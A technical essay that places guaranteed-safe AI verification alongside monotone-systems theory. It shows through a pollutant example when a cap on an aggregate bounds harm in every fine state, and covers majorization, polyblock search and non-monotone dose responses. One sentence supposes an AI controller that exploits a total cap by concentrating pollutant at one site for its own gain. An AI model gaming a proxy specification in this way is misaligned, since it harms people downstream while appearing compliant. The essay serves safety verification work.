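# Monotone harm functions and monotone dynamics: when a bound on an aggregate also bounds every fine-grained state

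## What a coarse safety bound has to establish

A coarse safety bound is a limit on a summary of a system, such as the total mass of a pollutant in a river basin or the peak load on a power grid. Harm usually depends on more than the summary. A basin can stay within its limit while nearly all of the pollutant sits at the one intake that supplies a town. To claim that a cap on the total protects the town, a regulator therefore has to show that the town is safe for every way the pollutant could be distributed across the basin.

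Monotonicity supplies one such argument. A rule is monotone if a higher input never gives a lower output. If harm never falls as amounts rise, and more pollutant now never means less of it anywhere later, an analyst can pick one state with at least as much pollutant everywhere as any state the cap permits. The harm that follows from it is an upper bound on the harm from every permitted state. Monotone dynamics have a long-standing theory, and *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues, 2026) points to applications in biology, traffic flow, microgrids and autonomous vehicles.

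### The guaranteed-safe setting

The problem arises in guaranteed-safe AI, a family of approaches that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines by three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. It takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable by giving each pair of AI policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. A *verifier* is an algorithm that computes or estimates that number, ideally with a proof that outsiders can check, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. The paper adds that the world model should cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, "if feasible", overapproximate them. An overapproximating model allows everything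 the real world can do, and possibly more, so a proof that nothing bad happens in the model also holds for the world.

This leaves open how much detail the model keeps. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for enough to express the specification. They also note that a more abstract state space can make specifications easier to write and proofs easier to find, but predictions less accurate. The need to measure harm also favours less detail. "Harm" is hard to formalise, so people who write specifications look for proxies that they can define and measure, and totals and maxima are obvious candidates. Some of the paper's own examples are already aggregates. Its data-centre example includes compliance with compute caps, which leave out what the computation was for. Its discussion of risk assessment mentions limits on the yearly frequency of adverse events of a given size, which leave out who suffered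 the events.

Under Goodhart's law, a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once someone optimises against the proxy. For example, a cap on the total amount of a pollutant does not prevent an AI controller from concentrating it at one site if the controller gains something by doing so. The analyst therefore has to assume the worst split of the total that the cap allows, rather than the typical one.

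When part of the world is too complex to predict (human behaviour is the main example), the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues lets the model list a set of possible behaviours and requires the verifier to check the specification for every one. An unknown split can be handled the same way. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), an early plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), likewise calls for guarantees that hold across an infinite family of plausible initial conditions. The states under a cap form such a family. Nobody can check them one at a time, but with monotonicity one calculation may cover them all.

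### A pollutant at connected sites

We will use a small invented example to explain the definitions. Its domain is realistic, since Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's revised plan of May 2026, lists water and wastewater operations among its example applications.

A watercourse has three sites (upstream, middle and downstream), which hold x₁, x₂ and x₃ kilograms of a pollutant. The *fine state* is the full list of variables that determine harm, here x = (x₁, x₂, x₃). A *coarse variable* c(x) is a quantity computed from the fine state that keeps less detail, here the total x₁ + x₂ + x₃. A regulator limits this total to 10 kg. The *compatible fine states* are those whose coarse variable is within the limit. For example, (4, 3, 3) and (10, 0, 0) are compatible because each totals 10 kg, but (6, 6, 0) is not, because it totals 12 kg.

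A *harm function* h gives each fine state a number for how bad it is. Suppose the upstream site supplies drinking water, so that a kilogram there does five times the damage of a kilogram elsewhere, and h(x) = 5x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Three states with the same total of 10 kg then differ widely:

| Fine state | Total | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 5, 5) | 10 | 10 |
| (4, 3, 3) | 10 | 26 |
| (10, 0, 0) | 10 | 50 |

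Each day, half of the pollutant at the upstream site flows to the middle site, and half of the amount at the middle site flows downstream, where it stays. If the amounts start at (10, 0, 0), they become (5, 5, 0) after one day and (2.5, 5, 2.5) after two. The total remains 10 unless someone discharges more.

### Orders, monotone functions and lower sets

A *partial order* is a rule that ranks some pairs of states as lower and higher and can leave other pairs unranked. Every state ranks at or below itself. If x ranks at or below y, and y at or below z, then x ranks at or below z. Two different states cannot each rank below the other. The usual choice for lists of amounts is the componentwise order, where x ≤ y means that xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every i. In this order, (1, 2) lies below (1, 3).

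The states (1, 3) and (2, 1), both with the downstream site empty, cannot be ordered componentwise, because the first has less pollutant upstream and more in the middle. Saoud and colleagues call such pairs incomparable. Their totals are 4 and 3, but their harm scores are 8 and 11, so the state with less pollutant is more harmful. A harm function can therefore respect the componentwise order and still rank states differently from the total, which is why a limit on the total is not enough by itself.

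A function f is *monotone* if x ≤ y always implies f(x) ≤ f(y). The harm function above is monotone because none of its weights is negative. The function |x₁ − x₂| is not monotone, since it equals 5 at (5, 0) but 0 at the higher state (5, 5). Dynamics are monotone if raising the starting state never lowers any component of a later state. The daily flow rule is monotone because each site's new amount is a sum of non-negative shares of the old amounts. For differential equations, the corresponding test is the Kamke condition.

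A *lower set* contains every state below any of its members. Among non-negative amounts, the states compatible with the pollutant cap form a lower set. For example, if (4, 3, 3) meets the cap, so does (4, 2, 3). A harm function h is monotone exactly when, for every level H, the states with harm at most H form a lower set. If h is monotone and y has harm at most H, then every state below y also has harm at most H. Conversely, if the states with harm at most H form a lower set for every H, then for any x ≤ y, the lower set for H = h(y) contains y and therefore x, so h(x) ≤ h(y).

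This is useful because specifications often give a set of acceptable states rather than a graded score. Saoud and colleagues apply the idea to whole histories. They call a specification "lower-closed" if any history that stays below an acceptable one at every step is also acceptable.

### The argument, premise by premise

C is the limit on the coarse variable, and Fₜ(x) is the state the system reaches t days after starting at x. The argument has three requirements.

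1. The coarse limit confines the fine states. There is a state m, the *dominating state*, with x ≤ m for every x that satisfies c(x) ≤ C.
2. Harm is monotone in the order: x ≤ y implies h(x) ≤ h(y).
3. The dynamics preserve the order: x ≤ y implies Fₜ(x) ≤ Fₜ(y).

Since x ≤ m, premise 3 gives Fₜ(x) ≤ Fₜ(m), and premise 2 then gives h(Fₜ(x)) ≤ h(Fₜ(m)). A single simulation from m therefore bounds the harm on every later day for every compatible starting state.

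In the pollutant case, no site can hold more than the whole 10 kg, so (10, 10, 10) dominates every state within the cap. Its total is 30 kg, well over the cap, so the resulting bound can be loose. After one day this state becomes (5, 10, 15), with harm 50. The true worst-case harm on that day is 30, which occurs when all the pollutant starts upstream.

Premise 3 can be replaced by a bound on the coarse variable that doesn't require tracking the fine state. Suppose there is a nondecreasing function G such that tomorrow's total is at most G of today's total. If today's total is at most C, tomorrow's is at most G(C), the next day's is at most G(G(C)), and so on. The analyst then applies premises 1 and 2 to each day's limit. G(C) is C if there are no new discharges, and C + 2 if up to 2 kg is discharged each day.

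With no discharges, the bound on the total implies that the downstream site never holds more than 10 kg, whereas the simulation from the dominating state allows 15 kg there after a day. The simulation also shows that at most 5 kg remains upstream, which cannot be inferred from the total. Both bounds are valid, so the analyst may keep the lower figure at each site. This gives (5, 10, 10) and a harm ceiling of 45, which is lower than either route gives alone.

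The consequences of a missing premise depend on which one is missing. If the first fails, the analyst at least finds out, because there is no m to simulate. Suppose the regulator lets operators enter removal credits as negative amounts. Then (100, −95, 0) has a net total of 5 and meets the cap, as do states with far larger entries of opposite sign, so no state lies above all the states that meet the cap.

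Failures of premise 2 are harder to notice. Suppose a tank receives an acid and an alkali in equivalent units, at most 5 of each, and harm is the imbalance |x₁ − x₂|. The dominating state (5, 5) is neutral and harmless, but the compatible state (5, 0) has a harm of 5. An analyst who checks only the dominating state would wrongly conclude that every compatible state is harmless.

The same can happen with premise 3. Suppose a treatment unit at the upstream site switches on at 8 kg and removes everything there within the day. Starting with 10 kg upstream then ends cleaner than starting with 7 kg, so a simulation from the supposedly worst state misses the harm that the milder start later causes. If the total has no bound of its own either, the cap is guaranteed only for the day on which someone measures the total.

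The argument must also use the same order throughout. A function or system is always monotone with respect to a particular order, as *Algorithmic and Complexity Results for Decompositions of Biological Networks into Monotone Subsystems* states explicitly for dynamics. If the dynamics preserve one order and harm increases in another, a bound on the states in the first order does not by itself bound harm.

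The premises also differ in whether they concern verification or validation, a standard distinction in engineering. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, uses "verification" for showing that a system meets its specification and "validation" for ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society. Proving that the total stays under 10 kg is verification, while showing that a cap on the total keeps harm acceptable is validation, which depends mostly on premises 1 and 2. Validation is needed because an intake could be poisoned even if the proof about the total is correct.

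### Monotonicity in the guaranteed-safe literature

The central definitions of guaranteed-safe AI do not include a monotonicity condition on harm or on the world's dynamics. No published work on the framework appears to state one either, though the literature is scattered and some paper may do so.

Dalrymple and colleagues do use orders, but for other purposes. One ranks the rules in a rulebook for autonomous vehicles. Another appears in their definition of a sound abstraction, which relates detailed dynamics to coarser ones, and a third concerns the running time of a verifier whose estimates improve as it works. Their sketch of a formal definition of harm comes closer, because it ranks outcomes from worse to better. It gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and an event causes harm if it brings about an outcome below a default utility when an alternative event would have led to a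 better one. But nothing ties the ranking to physical amounts, so utility could fall, rise and fall again as a concentration increases.

Later and related work is just as general. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), harm is a yes-or-no event whose probability "can be any function" of the theory, the context and the data. Ammann describes specifications as, for example, upper bounds on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, and lists many kinds of proof certificate without requiring any order on states. This generality is understandable because the framework is meant for code translation and medical diagnosis as well as physical flows. However, the framework by itself gives no shortcut from a bound on an aggregate to a bound on every fine-grained state.

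*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) tests whether a risk evaluator is monotone as security controls get stronger. Each control has a strength from 0 to 3, and an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution) searches for a pair of settings that violates monotonicity. If it finds none, monotonicity holds over the whole finite range. The order is on mitigations, not states of the world, but the same search could test premise 2 for a harm function on a small discrete grid.

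Other work measures the error in a coarse model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to world models that agents can learn with "measurable abstraction error". A small error is useful if it is measured on the variables that determine harm. Bounding only the error in the total would not help in the pollutant case, because the total can be exactly right while the split remains unknown.

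The closest match to the argument above comes from control theory. Saoud and colleagues pair monotone dynamics with lower-closed specifications, though they do not present the work as guaranteed-safe AI. Their relation between a system and its simplified model requires only that the system's output lie below the model's, up to a chosen tolerance, whereas traditional relations require the two outputs to stay close. They adopt it because traditional relations do not use a system's particular structure and tend to produce overly conservative models.

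## From a limit on the aggregate to a limit on every fine state

Even at a single moment, before anything flows, states that meet the same cap can differ widely in harm, as they did in the three-site watercourse. The analyst needs the worst harm among all compatible states. If z is the limit on the coarse variable, this is

W(z) = sup { h(x) : c(x) ≤ z },

where sup, the supremum, is the smallest number that none of these harms exceeds. Any figure at or above W(z) is a sound bound, and any lower figure is wrong for at least one compatible state. For the watercourse, W(10) is 50.

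This definition does not require harm to be monotone. For the tank of acid and alkali, where harm is the imbalance between the two, W is correctly 5 even though the dominating state is harmless. Monotone harm makes W easier to compute, because the analyst can ignore every compatible state that lies below another. How much work this saves depends on whether one state remains or many.

### Harm that depends only on the aggregate

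In the easiest case, h(x) = g(c(x)) for some nondecreasing function g. Every split of a given total is then equally harmful, and if some state reaches the limit z, W(z) = g(z). An example is a town that draws its water from a lake in which the pollutant from all the sites has mixed. This case doesn't apply if any two states have equal totals but unequal harms, and the watercourse has many such pairs.

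Engineers often end up in this case because of how they write the specification. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems*, define safety as a condition on a system's outputs, which are weighted sums of its state variables, so two states with the same outputs are equally safe by definition. They replace linear systems of up to about a thousand variables with models of tens of variables, bound the error in each output, and allow for that error when they check the smaller model.

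The same allowance works for harm. If h(x) never differs from g(c(x)) by more than δ, then W(z) ≤ g(z) + δ. But establishing δ for the watercourse requires finding the worst split anyway. At a total of 10 kg, harm ranges from 10 to 50, so the best single estimate is 30, with an error of up to 20, and the bound is 50 again. A regulator who can measure the upstream site separately can do better by capping 5x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which equals the harm, instead of the plain total.

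### One compatible state above all the others

Suppose the regulator caps the maximum, so that no site may hold more than z. The compatible states then fill a box with top corner (z, …, z). This corner is itself compatible and lies above every other compatible state, so for any monotone harm function h, the worst-case harm W(z) equals h(z, …, z). We call such a state an *exact* dominating state.

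With two or more sites, a cap on the total has no exact dominating state. Any one site may hold the whole allowance, so the lowest dominating state is again (z, …, z), whose total exceeds the cap. In the watercourse, this state's harm is 70, while the true worst case under the cap is 50.

A general result about Galois connections explains the difference. A coarse variable c and a function γ form a *Galois connection* if, for every x and z,

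c(x) ≤ z exactly when x ≤ γ(z).

Here γ turns a limit z on the aggregate into a fine state γ(z). The left-to-right direction of the condition means that every fine state compatible with the limit is at or below γ(z). The right-to-left direction means that every fine state at or below γ(z) is compatible with the limit. If the aggregate is the maximum, γ(z) = (z, …, z) satisfies both directions. If it is the total, the same γ satisfies only the left-to-right direction.

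Whether a suitable γ exists depends on whether c preserves least upper bounds. The least upper bound, or *join*, of a family of states is the lowest state that lies above all of them. For lists of amounts, the join has the largest amount at each site. A coarse variable *preserves joins* if its value at a join is always the least upper bound of its values at the members. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018), a textbook on applied category theory, proves that a monotone c on a set of states with all joins belongs to a Galois connection if and only if it preserves joins. *Lattice Theory in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) gives γ(z) as the join of all x with c(x) ≤ z. If c preserves joins, then c(γ(z)) is the least upper bound of numbers that are all at most z, so γ(z) respects the limit.

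The total fails this condition. The states (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) each total 10, but their join (10, 10, 0) totals 20.

Every coarse variable c(x) that preserves joins is the largest of a set of scores, one for each site. This is because any state is the join of states with pollutant at only one site; for example, (4, 3, 3) is the join of (4, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The scoring rule can differ between sites. For example, each score could be the amount present divided by that site's own legal limit. Totals, averages and counts of contaminated sites don't preserve joins, because they add up contributions from different sites.

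The condition also covers infinite families, since *Notes on Category Theory with examples from basic mathematics* (2019) requires c to preserve "all suprema". A gauge that rounds down to whole kilograms fails this condition. It reads 0 for every amount below 1 kg, but the least upper bound of those amounts is 1 kg, which reads 1. There is therefore no greatest amount that meets a limit of 0 on the reading. This makes little practical difference, because an analyst can use 1 kg as the dominating amount.

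### A hundred sites under one cap

Under a cap on the total, many states are at the top of the compatible set. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Saoud and Arcak, 2023) defines a *maximal element* of a set as a member that no other member lies above. Here the maximal states are those that use the whole allowance. No two of them can be compared, because raising the amount at one site means lowering it at another. With 100 sites and a cap of 100 kg, divided in whole kilograms, there are about 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ maximal states.

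When harm is monotone, the analyst can skip every state that leaves some of the allowance unused. This helps only a little, because the maximal states still form a 99-dimensional set when amounts are continuous.

Suppose that harm is the sum of the squares of the amounts, h(x) = x₁² + … + x₁₀₀². As an alternative, suppose that each site does no harm up to 5 kg and one unit of harm for each kilogram above that, so that h(x) is the sum of max(0, xᵢ − 5). Both functions are monotone. With a cap of 100 kg on the total, they give:

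| Fine state | Total | Sum of squares | Excess over 5 kg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 kg at every site | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 kg at one site | 100 | 10,000 | 95 |
| Dominating state, 100 kg at every site | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,500 |

The concentrated state is the worst case for both functions. The sum of squares x₁² + … + x₁₀₀² is never more than (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀)² when the amounts are non-negative. For the excess, a site with at most 100 kg contributes at most 0.95 per kilogram, so 100 kg can contribute at most 95.

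The dominating state overstates the worst case by a factor of 100 in both columns, because it has the full allowance at each of the 100 sites and the harm is summed over all of them. The resulting bound is still safe, but it can be too loose to be useful. For example, if the town could tolerate a sum of squares of 50,000, the cap on the total would be strict enough, but an analyst who looked only at the dominating state would reject the cap.

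As in the watercourse, a state with a lower total can be more harmful. Under the sum of squares, a single site with 10 kg has a harm of 100. Twenty sites with 1 kg each hold twice as much pollutant, but their harm is 20. The worst case still rises with the cap, from W(10) = 100 to W(20) = 400, so a lower cap gives a better guarantee.

### Majorization and the worst split

One can find the worst split without searching by ranking states by how unevenly they divide a total. This ranking is called *majorization*, and Marshall and Olkin's 1979 book *Inequalities: Theory of Majorization and Its Applications* brought it to a wide audience. Arnold's 2007 survey of later applications, *Majorization*, gives the standard definition. A state x majorizes y if the two have the same total and, for every k, the k smallest amounts in x add up to no more than the k smallest in y. Equivalently, the k largest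 in x add up to at least as much as the k largest in y.

For example, (10, 0, 0) majorizes (4, 3, 3), since its largest amount is at least as large (10 against 4), its two largest amounts have at least as large a sum (10 against 7), and the totals are equal. Neither of (6, 2, 2) and (5, 5, 0) majorizes the other, because the first has the larger top amount but the second has the larger sum of its top two. The fully concentrated state majorizes every other split of the same total, and every split majorizes the even one.

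A function h is *Schur-convex* if h(x) ≥ h(y) whenever x majorizes y. Such a harm function never falls when the split becomes more uneven, so concentration is the worst case. Arnold's simplest example is a sum g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ) with g convex, so each extra kilogram at a site adds at least as much harm as the one before. Both harm functions in the table have this form.

For other functions, it is enough to show that h never rises when the amounts at two sites are evened out. This is because, if x majorizes y, a finite number of such steps leads from x to y, a result restated in *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026). Showing that no step raises h can still be difficult. Arnold recounts Proschan's conjecture that randomly placed arcs of fixed total length are more likely to cover a circle if their lengths are more unequal. Huffer and Shepp eventually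 proved it by making a small change to two unequal lengths.

A cap is an inequality, so the analyst also has to compare states with different totals. *Weak majorization* does this by dropping the requirement of equal totals and keeping the comparisons of the k largest amounts. By a theorem in *Unitarily invariant norms* (2026), y weakly majorizes x exactly when one can get from x to y in two stages, first by raising amounts and then by making the split more uneven. A harm function that is both monotone and Schur-convex never falls at either stage. Under a cap of z on the total, the k largest amounts in a compatible state can't add up to more than z, so (z, 0, …, 0) weakly majorizes every compatible state. Hence

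W(z) = h(z, 0, …, 0).

One calculation is again enough, and this time it is exact because the analyst has changed the order. When only the total is limited, no allowed state dominates all the others componentwise, but one does in weak majorization. Weak majorization is strictly a preorder, because (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) are different states that rank equal. However, harm has to satisfy a stronger condition, and a bound on later days would also need dynamics that preserve the new order.

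Many monotone harm functions fail the stronger condition. Arnold describes a disease model by Eisenberg in which spreading contacts over more partners raises the risk of infection. A susceptible person makes a fixed number of contacts with carriers, who differ in how easily they transmit the disease. The person can stay with one randomly chosen partner or pick again for each contact. Tong proved that the probability of escaping infection is Schur-convex in the numbers of contacts per pick, so the risk is highest when the contacts are spread evenly across picks. As an invented example, suppose that half of the carriers never transmit the disease and the other half transmit it with probability 0.5 at each contact. Ten contacts with one partner carry a risk of about 50%, and ten contacts with a new random partner each time carry a risk of about 94%.

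The worst split can also lie between the extremes. Let harm be the number of sites with at least 5 kg. With 100 kg, the even split has a harm of 0 and the concentrated state a harm of 1, but 20 sites with 5 kg each have a harm of 20. The dominating state has a harm of 100. An analyst who tested only the two extremes would understate the worst case by a factor of 20.

Schur-convexity also requires symmetry, meaning that harm doesn't depend on which site holds which amount. Harm in the watercourse isn't symmetric, because 10 kg does more damage upstream than in the middle. If harm is convex as a function of the whole state (harm midway between two states is never more than the average of the harm at those states), the worst state under a total cap still has everything at one site. The analyst then has to calculate the harm with the full amount at each site in turn, which takes three calculations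 for the watercourse and 100 for the larger example.

### Tighter limits

If W(z) is too high, the regulator can add to the limit on the total, such as by setting a maximum for each site or limiting the totals for separate blocks of sites. The next table gives the true worst case for the same two harm functions, followed by the value at the lowest dominating state.

| Limits on the 100 sites | Sum of squares: worst / dominating | Excess over 5 kg: worst / dominating |
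| --- | --- | --- |
| Total of 100 kg | 10,000 / 1,000,000 | 95 / 9,500 |
| Total of 100 kg and at most 10 kg per site | 1,000 / 10,000 | 50 / 500 |
| Ten blocks of ten sites, at most 10 kg per block | 1,000 / 10,000 | 50 / 500 |
| At most 1 kg per site | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |

Adding a maximum of 10 kg per site reduces the largest possible sum of squares by a factor of 10, because each xᵢ² is then at most 10xᵢ and the sum is at most 10 times the total. The bound from the dominating state falls by a factor of 100 but is still ten times too high. The bound is exact when the maximum is set at the threshold for harm. For example, with at most 5 kg per site, the excess over 5 kg is zero at every compatible state and at the dominating state.

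Limits on block totals give the same figures here because the worst state is still ten sites with 10 kg each, one in every block. They are stricter, however, since a limit of 10 kg per block implies both the overall limit and the site maximum. This matters when harm accumulates locally. Suppose that each block drains into its own reservoir and harm is the sum of the squared block totals. Harm can then reach 10,000 under the site maximum, because all 100 kg may lie in one block, but cannot exceed 1,000 under the block limits.

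The limits also differ in how much monitoring they need. Ten meters are enough to enforce ten block totals, whereas enforcing a maximum generally requires some assurance about each of the 100 sites. If k equal blocks share the 100 kg allowance equally, the worst sum of squares is 10,000/k, and the sum for the dominating state is larger by a factor equal to the number of sites per block. Measuring the blocks without limiting them helps less, because the worst case then depends on the readings, and the bound is still 10,000 if one block holds all 100 kg.

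### Searching the maximal states

If the regulator can't change the limits and harm is neither convex nor Schur-convex, the remaining option is to optimise over the compatible states. Monotonicity helps because the analyst doesn't need to list the maximal states. As Saoud and Arcak note, a set lies below a collection B exactly when each of its members lies below some member of B. If the compatible states lie below B, the highest harm in B is an upper bound on the harm of every compatible state. A collection of moderate size can give a much tighter bound than a single dominating state.

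*Refined outer-approximation algorithms for monotonic optimisation* (Rashwan, 2026) improves *polyblock outer approximation*, an established algorithm for building these collections. A polyblock is a union of boxes, and a monotone function reaches its maximum over a polyblock at the top corner of one of its boxes. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with one corner that dominates all compatible states.
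2. Take the corner with the highest harm and move down from it in a straight line to the edge of the compatible set, at a point p.
3. Discard all states that exceed p at every site, since none of them can be compatible.
4. Replace the old corner with up to n new ones, each lowered to the level of p at one site, and repeat from step 2.

Every compatible state lies below at least one corner, so the analyst can stop at any point and still have a sound bound. Rashwan demonstrates his software by maximising x₁² + x₂² subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, with x₁ at most 1 and x₂ at most 0.5. The first corner is (1, 0.5), which gives a bound of 1.25. Lowering both amounts equally leads to p = (0.75, 0.25), so the new corners are (0.75, 0.5) and (1, 0.25), and the bound falls to 1.0625. Another round lowers it to about 1.016, close to the true maximum of 1 at (1, 0).

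Rashwan's fastest variants guarantee the result only for states that stay feasible when every amount rises by a small δ. Under a total cap, the worst states lie exactly on the boundary, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. An analyst can fix this by running the solver with a cap of z + nδ, where n is the number of sites. The solver also stops within ε of the maximum, so the safety bound to report is the harm it found plus ε.

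Finding p takes repeated tests of whether a state respects the limit. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues, 2026) replaces these tests with one evaluation of a neural network, which makes the search 3.0 to 4.7 times faster than running the tests on a learned model of the constraint. But the network's errors shift the boundary of the compatible set, so the resulting bound is sound only if those errors are also bounded.

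The main obstacle is the number of variables. Rashwan tested random problems with quadratic functions whose coefficients were all non-negative, allowing one hour for each. The best variant solved all 20 problems with five variables but 4 of the 20 with six. It did better on monotone neural networks, solving 19 of 20 with six variables, but every variant's running time grew exponentially with the number of variables. Without further structure, problems with 100 sites are far too large to solve this way.

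Better software cannot remove the difficulty entirely. Suppose that certain pairs of sites are linked, for instance because their water mixes downstream, and harm is the sum of the products xᵢxⱼ over the linked pairs. This function is monotone. For a total of R, the Motzkin–Straus theorem, as *Motzkin-Straus Optimization on an Entropy-Computing Platform* (2026) states it, gives a worst case of

(R²/2)(1 − 1/ω),

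where ω is the size of the largest group of sites in which every pair is linked. With 100 kg, the worst harm is 2,500 if ω is 2 and 4,500 if ω is 10. Anyone who could compute the worst case exactly could therefore read off ω, and finding ω is a standard NP-hard problem, which means that no known algorithm solves all large instances in reasonable time. *Self-concordance is NP-hard* (2013) draws the same conclusion for maximising quadratic functions under a fixed total in general. A rough bound is easy in this example, however. The worst harm is always below R²/2, or 5,000, and if any two sites are linked it is at least half of that.

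Rough bounds are also available when harm has diminishing returns, meaning that an extra kilogram anywhere adds less harm the more pollutant is already present. *Guaranteed Non-convex Optimization* (2016) proves that maximising monotone functions of this kind exactly is NP-hard over general lower sets with flat faces, but gives an algorithm with a guaranteed approximation. *Bridging the Gap Between General and Down-Closed Convex Sets in Submodular Maximization* (2024) gives the guarantee for monotone functions as 1 − 1/e, or about 63% of the maximum. If harm is zero when no pollutant is present and the algorithm finds a state with a harm of 40, the worst case is at most 40/(1 − 1/e), or about 63, plus an allowance for numerical error. The squares and the products of linked sites don't qualify, because with them an extra kilogram adds more harm as pollutant builds up.

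## Whether harm rises with exposure: dose, combination and distribution

Most of the shortcuts above depend on premise 2, that raising an amount never lowers harm. Measured harms can violate this premise, because some quantities are harmful when too low as well as too high, and one agent can cancel the effect of another. A total can also fall while the remaining exposure shifts to more vulnerable people. Harm may then still be monotone in the fine state, but judging it by the total is a mistake.

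### Too little and too much

In most cities, daily deaths are lowest at some moderate temperature and rise on both colder and hotter days. Harm follows a similar U-shape as intake of vitamins and minerals increases. *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses* (More, Benford and colleagues, 2021), an assessment for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), describes an acceptable range of intake for nutrients, with a risk of deficiency below it and of toxicity above it.

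Suppose the best daily intake of a mineral is 10 mg and the harm from an intake of x mg is |x − 10|. Under a cap of 12 mg, the dominating state is 12, where harm is 2. But a person who gets none of the mineral is also within the cap, with a harm of 10. No cap can rule out deficiency, so the regulator also needs a minimum.

Nobody is deficient in a plasticiser, so a change of direction is more surprising for synthetic chemicals. EFSA commissioned Beausoleil and colleagues to review studies that showed signs of one. They accepted only data sets with at least five dose groups and could analyse 179 from live animals. For each, they asked six questions:

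- Could chance fluctuations around a flat line explain the pattern?
- Could chance fluctuations around a monotone curve explain it?
- Could a single outlying dose group explain it?
- Is the effect in one direction smaller than 5%?
- Is the curve implausibly steep?
- Does the curve have more or fewer than two directions?

Ten data sets (6%) got a "no" to all six questions, and 36 (20%) got a "no" to five. In most of the 179, a single outlying dose group probably caused the apparent turn.

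The 6% is not an estimate for chemicals in general, because Beausoleil and colleagues searched for reports of non-monotone responses, which raises the share. But many toxicity studies use too few doses to reveal a turn in the curve, and those studies are not counted. The statistics are also unsettled. For a thyroid hormone in young rats exposed to the antibacterial agent triclosan, five of the six answers indicated a turn, but a second method, based on resampling the data, gave a 56% probability that the curve is monotone.

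A response can change direction as the dose rises without the harm doing so. Caffeine makes mice and rats more active at low doses and less active at high ones, but More and colleagues consider it unclear whether either change is adverse. With resveratrol, a plant compound, the harm itself changed direction. In mice with drug-induced stomach ulcers, it reduced the damage at low doses but lost this benefit at higher ones. More and colleagues found no clear change of direction for bisphenol A, a food-packaging chemical about which many such claims have been made. They found a plausible one for the plasticiser DEHP, in testosterone levels after birth, but its consequences for health are uncertain.

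Tropane alkaloids, plant toxins that can contaminate food crops, slow the heart at lower doses and speed it up at higher ones. Measured as the departure from a normal heart rate, harm rises with dose, falls to zero at the dose where the two effects balance, and then rises again. If the permitted maximum lies near that dose, a safety analyst who tests only the maximum will see no effect, even though smaller doses slow the heart. EFSA avoided this problem by basing its limit on the highest dose too low to slow the heart, which protects against both effects.

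More and colleagues point out that two mechanisms, each monotone by itself, can together produce a non-monotone curve. The two must have opposite effects, because a sum of increasing functions is increasing. An analyst defending premise 2 can therefore look for any mechanism by which the agent reduces the harm.

### How common is hormesis?

Hormesis is a pattern in which a low dose of a toxic agent stimulates a response that a high dose inhibits. How often it occurs is disputed. Calabrese (2009), in *Hormesis*, defends a count based on 20,285 articles, which yielded 668 dose–response curves that met the entry rules. A curve counted as hormetic if it passed at least one of three tests at doses too low to cause observable harm:

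- At least one response differs from the untreated controls by a statistically significant amount.
- The error range of at least one response doesn't overlap with that of the controls.
- At least three responses are 10% or more above the controls.

By this standard, 245 curves (37%) were hormetic. The toxicologist Paul Mushak accepts only the significance test, which 74 of the 668 curves (11%) passed. Calabrese objects that only 213 curves came with a significance test, so the share should be 35%. Mushak (2010), in a reply also titled *Hormesis*, answers that the denominator depends on the question, and that he was asking what share of all the candidates passed. The 11% is correct for that question, but it counts every untested curve as a failure, so it is too low as an estimate of how often hormesis occurs. The 35% is a better estimate, but only if the tested curves are typical of the rest.

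Calabrese also pooled about 1,800 individual responses at low doses and found 2.5 above the control level for every one at or below it. He concluded that hormesis is more common than a plain threshold, below which a dose has no effect. Mushak's *Ad hoc and Fast Forward* (2009) objects to separating the points from their curves. If half of the curves were hormetic and half had a plain threshold, the ratio could approach 3 to 1, because all the points on the hormetic curves and half of those on the threshold curves would lie above the control level. By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 corresponds to only about 43% hormetic curves.

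Much of the evidence is also weak. In data on animal growth from the US National Toxicology Program, Calabrese and colleagues found hormesis in 128 of 409 curves (31%), but they rated the evidence as "low" for 98 of them, which leaves 30 curves, or 7% of the total. A stimulated response need not be a benefit either. *Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions* (2005) criticises calling hormesis "adaptive", a term that suggests the organism suffers no ill effects.

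Even if hormesis is common, it has a limited effect on a safety bound. If harm dips below its background level and then rises, the worst case under a cap is the larger of the harm at zero exposure and the harm at the cap, so the analyst only has to calculate those two values. The opposite shape, in which harm rises and then falls, is dangerous because the harm at the cap can be lower than the harm at some dose below it.

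### Agents that amplify or cancel each other

With two agents, harm can depend on the combination. Let

h(x) = x₁ + x₂ + k·x₁x₂,

where k measures the interaction. Suppose that each amount can be anything from 0 to 10.

If k = 0.2, each agent makes the other more harmful. Harm is still monotone, so the dominating state (10, 10) gives the correct worst case of 40. Testing the agents separately and adding the results gives a bound that is too low, because each agent alone does at most 10 units of harm and the sum of 20 is half the true figure.

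If k = −0.2, an extra unit of the first agent changes harm by 1 − 0.2x₂, which is negative once x₂ exceeds 5. Harm is 10 at the state (0, 10) but 0 at the dominating state (10, 10), so checking only the dominating state fails here, as it did for the tank of acid and alkali.

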